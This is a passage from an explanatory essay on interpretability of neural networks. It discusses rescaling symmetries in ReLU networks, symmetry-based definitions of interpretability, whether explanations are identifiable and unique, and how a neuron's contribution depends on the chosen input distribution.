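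The interaction basis is a proposed set of coordinates for each layer. It drops directions in which the activations don't vary or which don't affect the output, and aligns the rest with the directions that affect the output most. The basis stays the same, usually up to reflections, under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates with the inverse change in the next weights.

This removes much more than the scale of each neuron. A follow-up study found that a variant of the basis gave sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models. The variant was much less useful for large language models, so removing arbitrary coordinates wasn't enough to make a large model understandable, at least in that test.

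### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use the idea in a broader way. They propose that a model is interpretable for a particular user if it satisfies four requirements:

- **Inference equivariance:** the user can correctly predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
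- **Information invariance:** the model keeps only the input information that the task needs.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
- **Structural invariance:** the model has a form that the user can reason about.

Their example for the last requirement is a model based on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A student who can reason only with weighted sums can't simulate the model, but a researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can, because XOR equals x₁ + x₂ minus twice that term.

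That extra term is a ReLU neuron with outgoing weight −2. Rescaling it by 10 gives incoming weights of 10, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of −0.2, and the researcher can predict the outputs equally well. These four symmetries relate a model to its user, so they don't determine whether an explanation should cite −2 or −0.2. Rescaling invariance would be an additional requirement, which Barbiero and colleagues allow for by describing their framework as extensible.

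*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the symmetry approach as follows: if two internal descriptions produce the same behaviour but lead to different explanations, the difference comes from the choice of description and not from the model. This applies directly to rescaling. The paper objects that the proposal leaves unclear how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method, and that focusing on symmetries that suit humans could make researchers overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour.

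Earlier experiments partly answer the first objection for rescaling. Rescaling made pruning by weight size much less accurate in Gonon and colleagues' test, and it changed the error bars in Pal and Rai's. In both cases, a decision relied on a scale-dependent number, and the scale was not what the method assumed. The researchers applied these rescalings themselves, so the experiments show how the failure happens but not how often it happens in practice.

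The second objection is weaker against rescaling invariance, which doesn't depend on human concepts. But rescaling-invariant quantities omit how each neuron's scale is split between its incoming and outgoing weights, and Wang's example showed that explaining training still requires this information.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object that the four symmetries are hard to apply to existing black-box models, which may not satisfy them. They prefer to search for the simplest explanation within a chosen error tolerance, which makes interpretability a matter of degree. Their objection doesn't apply to rescaling in ReLU networks, where the symmetry is exact however the network was trained. But their approach still requires measuring an explanation's length, and rescaling can change that length if larger weights take more digits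 to write.

### Is invariance necessary, and is it sufficient?

The claim as a whole must be invariant under rescaling, but the individual numbers in it need not be. For example, "A outputs 7 and its outgoing weight is 2, so it adds 14" is a sound explanation of the output at (1, 1). In the rescaled network, the two numbers are 0.7 and 20, and A still adds 14. A conclusion based on only one of the two numbers is unreliable, because rescaling changes that number.

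Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if it is the same for hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish and different for hypotheses that it can. The number of weights meets the first condition for rescaled networks but not the second, because all networks of the same shape have the same number of weights. Path products do better because they differ between the one-neuron and eight-neuron versions of ReLU(x).

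How much must be identifiable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. For rescaling, the units also matter if the edit adds a fixed amount to a neuron's activation, as in the earlier example of adding 1 to A.

Even a fixed network can have several valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They then listed candidate explanations and tested them all by the standards researchers normally use.

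One test is to search for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its outputs on their own. Many circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. Another test is to start with an algorithm and swap internal values to see whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms got perfect scores, each at several places in the network.

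Rescaling can't be the cause, because the weights stayed fixed throughout. Both tests compare outputs after changes to the network, and in a ReLU network, rescaling the weights wouldn't change the results if you also rescaled the internal values used in the test. Invariance to rescaling therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict or control the network may be good enough.

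A claim can also be stronger than the evidence supports even when the measurement is invariant. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, showing that changing a neuron affects the average output is not enough to call the neuron necessary for a behaviour, because another part of the network might be able to take over its role. A large path product is even weaker evidence, because computing it doesn't involve changing the network.

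### Naming the inputs

Most statements about how much a neuron contributes must also specify a set of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, A adds about 4.0 to the output on average and B adds about 2.4. This 10 to 6 ratio equals the ratio of their norm products, and the same is true for any inputs spread evenly in all directions. For such inputs, the norm product is therefore a fair summary of average contribution in this network.

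Now suppose x₁ is always −2 and x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A's sum is never above −2, so A is always off and adds nothing, while B adds 3 on average. The weights, path products and norm products are the same as before, so A still has the larger norm product, but deleting A would not change any output on this data.

Gauderis and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of a faithful explanation, which they take from earlier work. The values at each step of the explanation must closely match the network's activations for inputs from a stated distribution. Taken literally, this definition also depends on the scale of the neurons. An explanation in which A's step has the value 7 at (1, 1) matches the original network but not the rescaled one, where A's activation is 0.7. Letting the values differ from the activations by a positive factor for each neuron, fixed across inputs,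 would solve this.

The choice of inputs also determines which edits an explanation can predict. Gauderis and colleagues point out that comparing an explanation with a model on natural data can show only that the explanation fits the model's normal behaviour. To show that it captures cause and effect, you also have to compare them after interventions. On the second dataset, "the output is 6x₂" fully describes the network's behaviour, but it gives the wrong answer if you set x₁ to 1.
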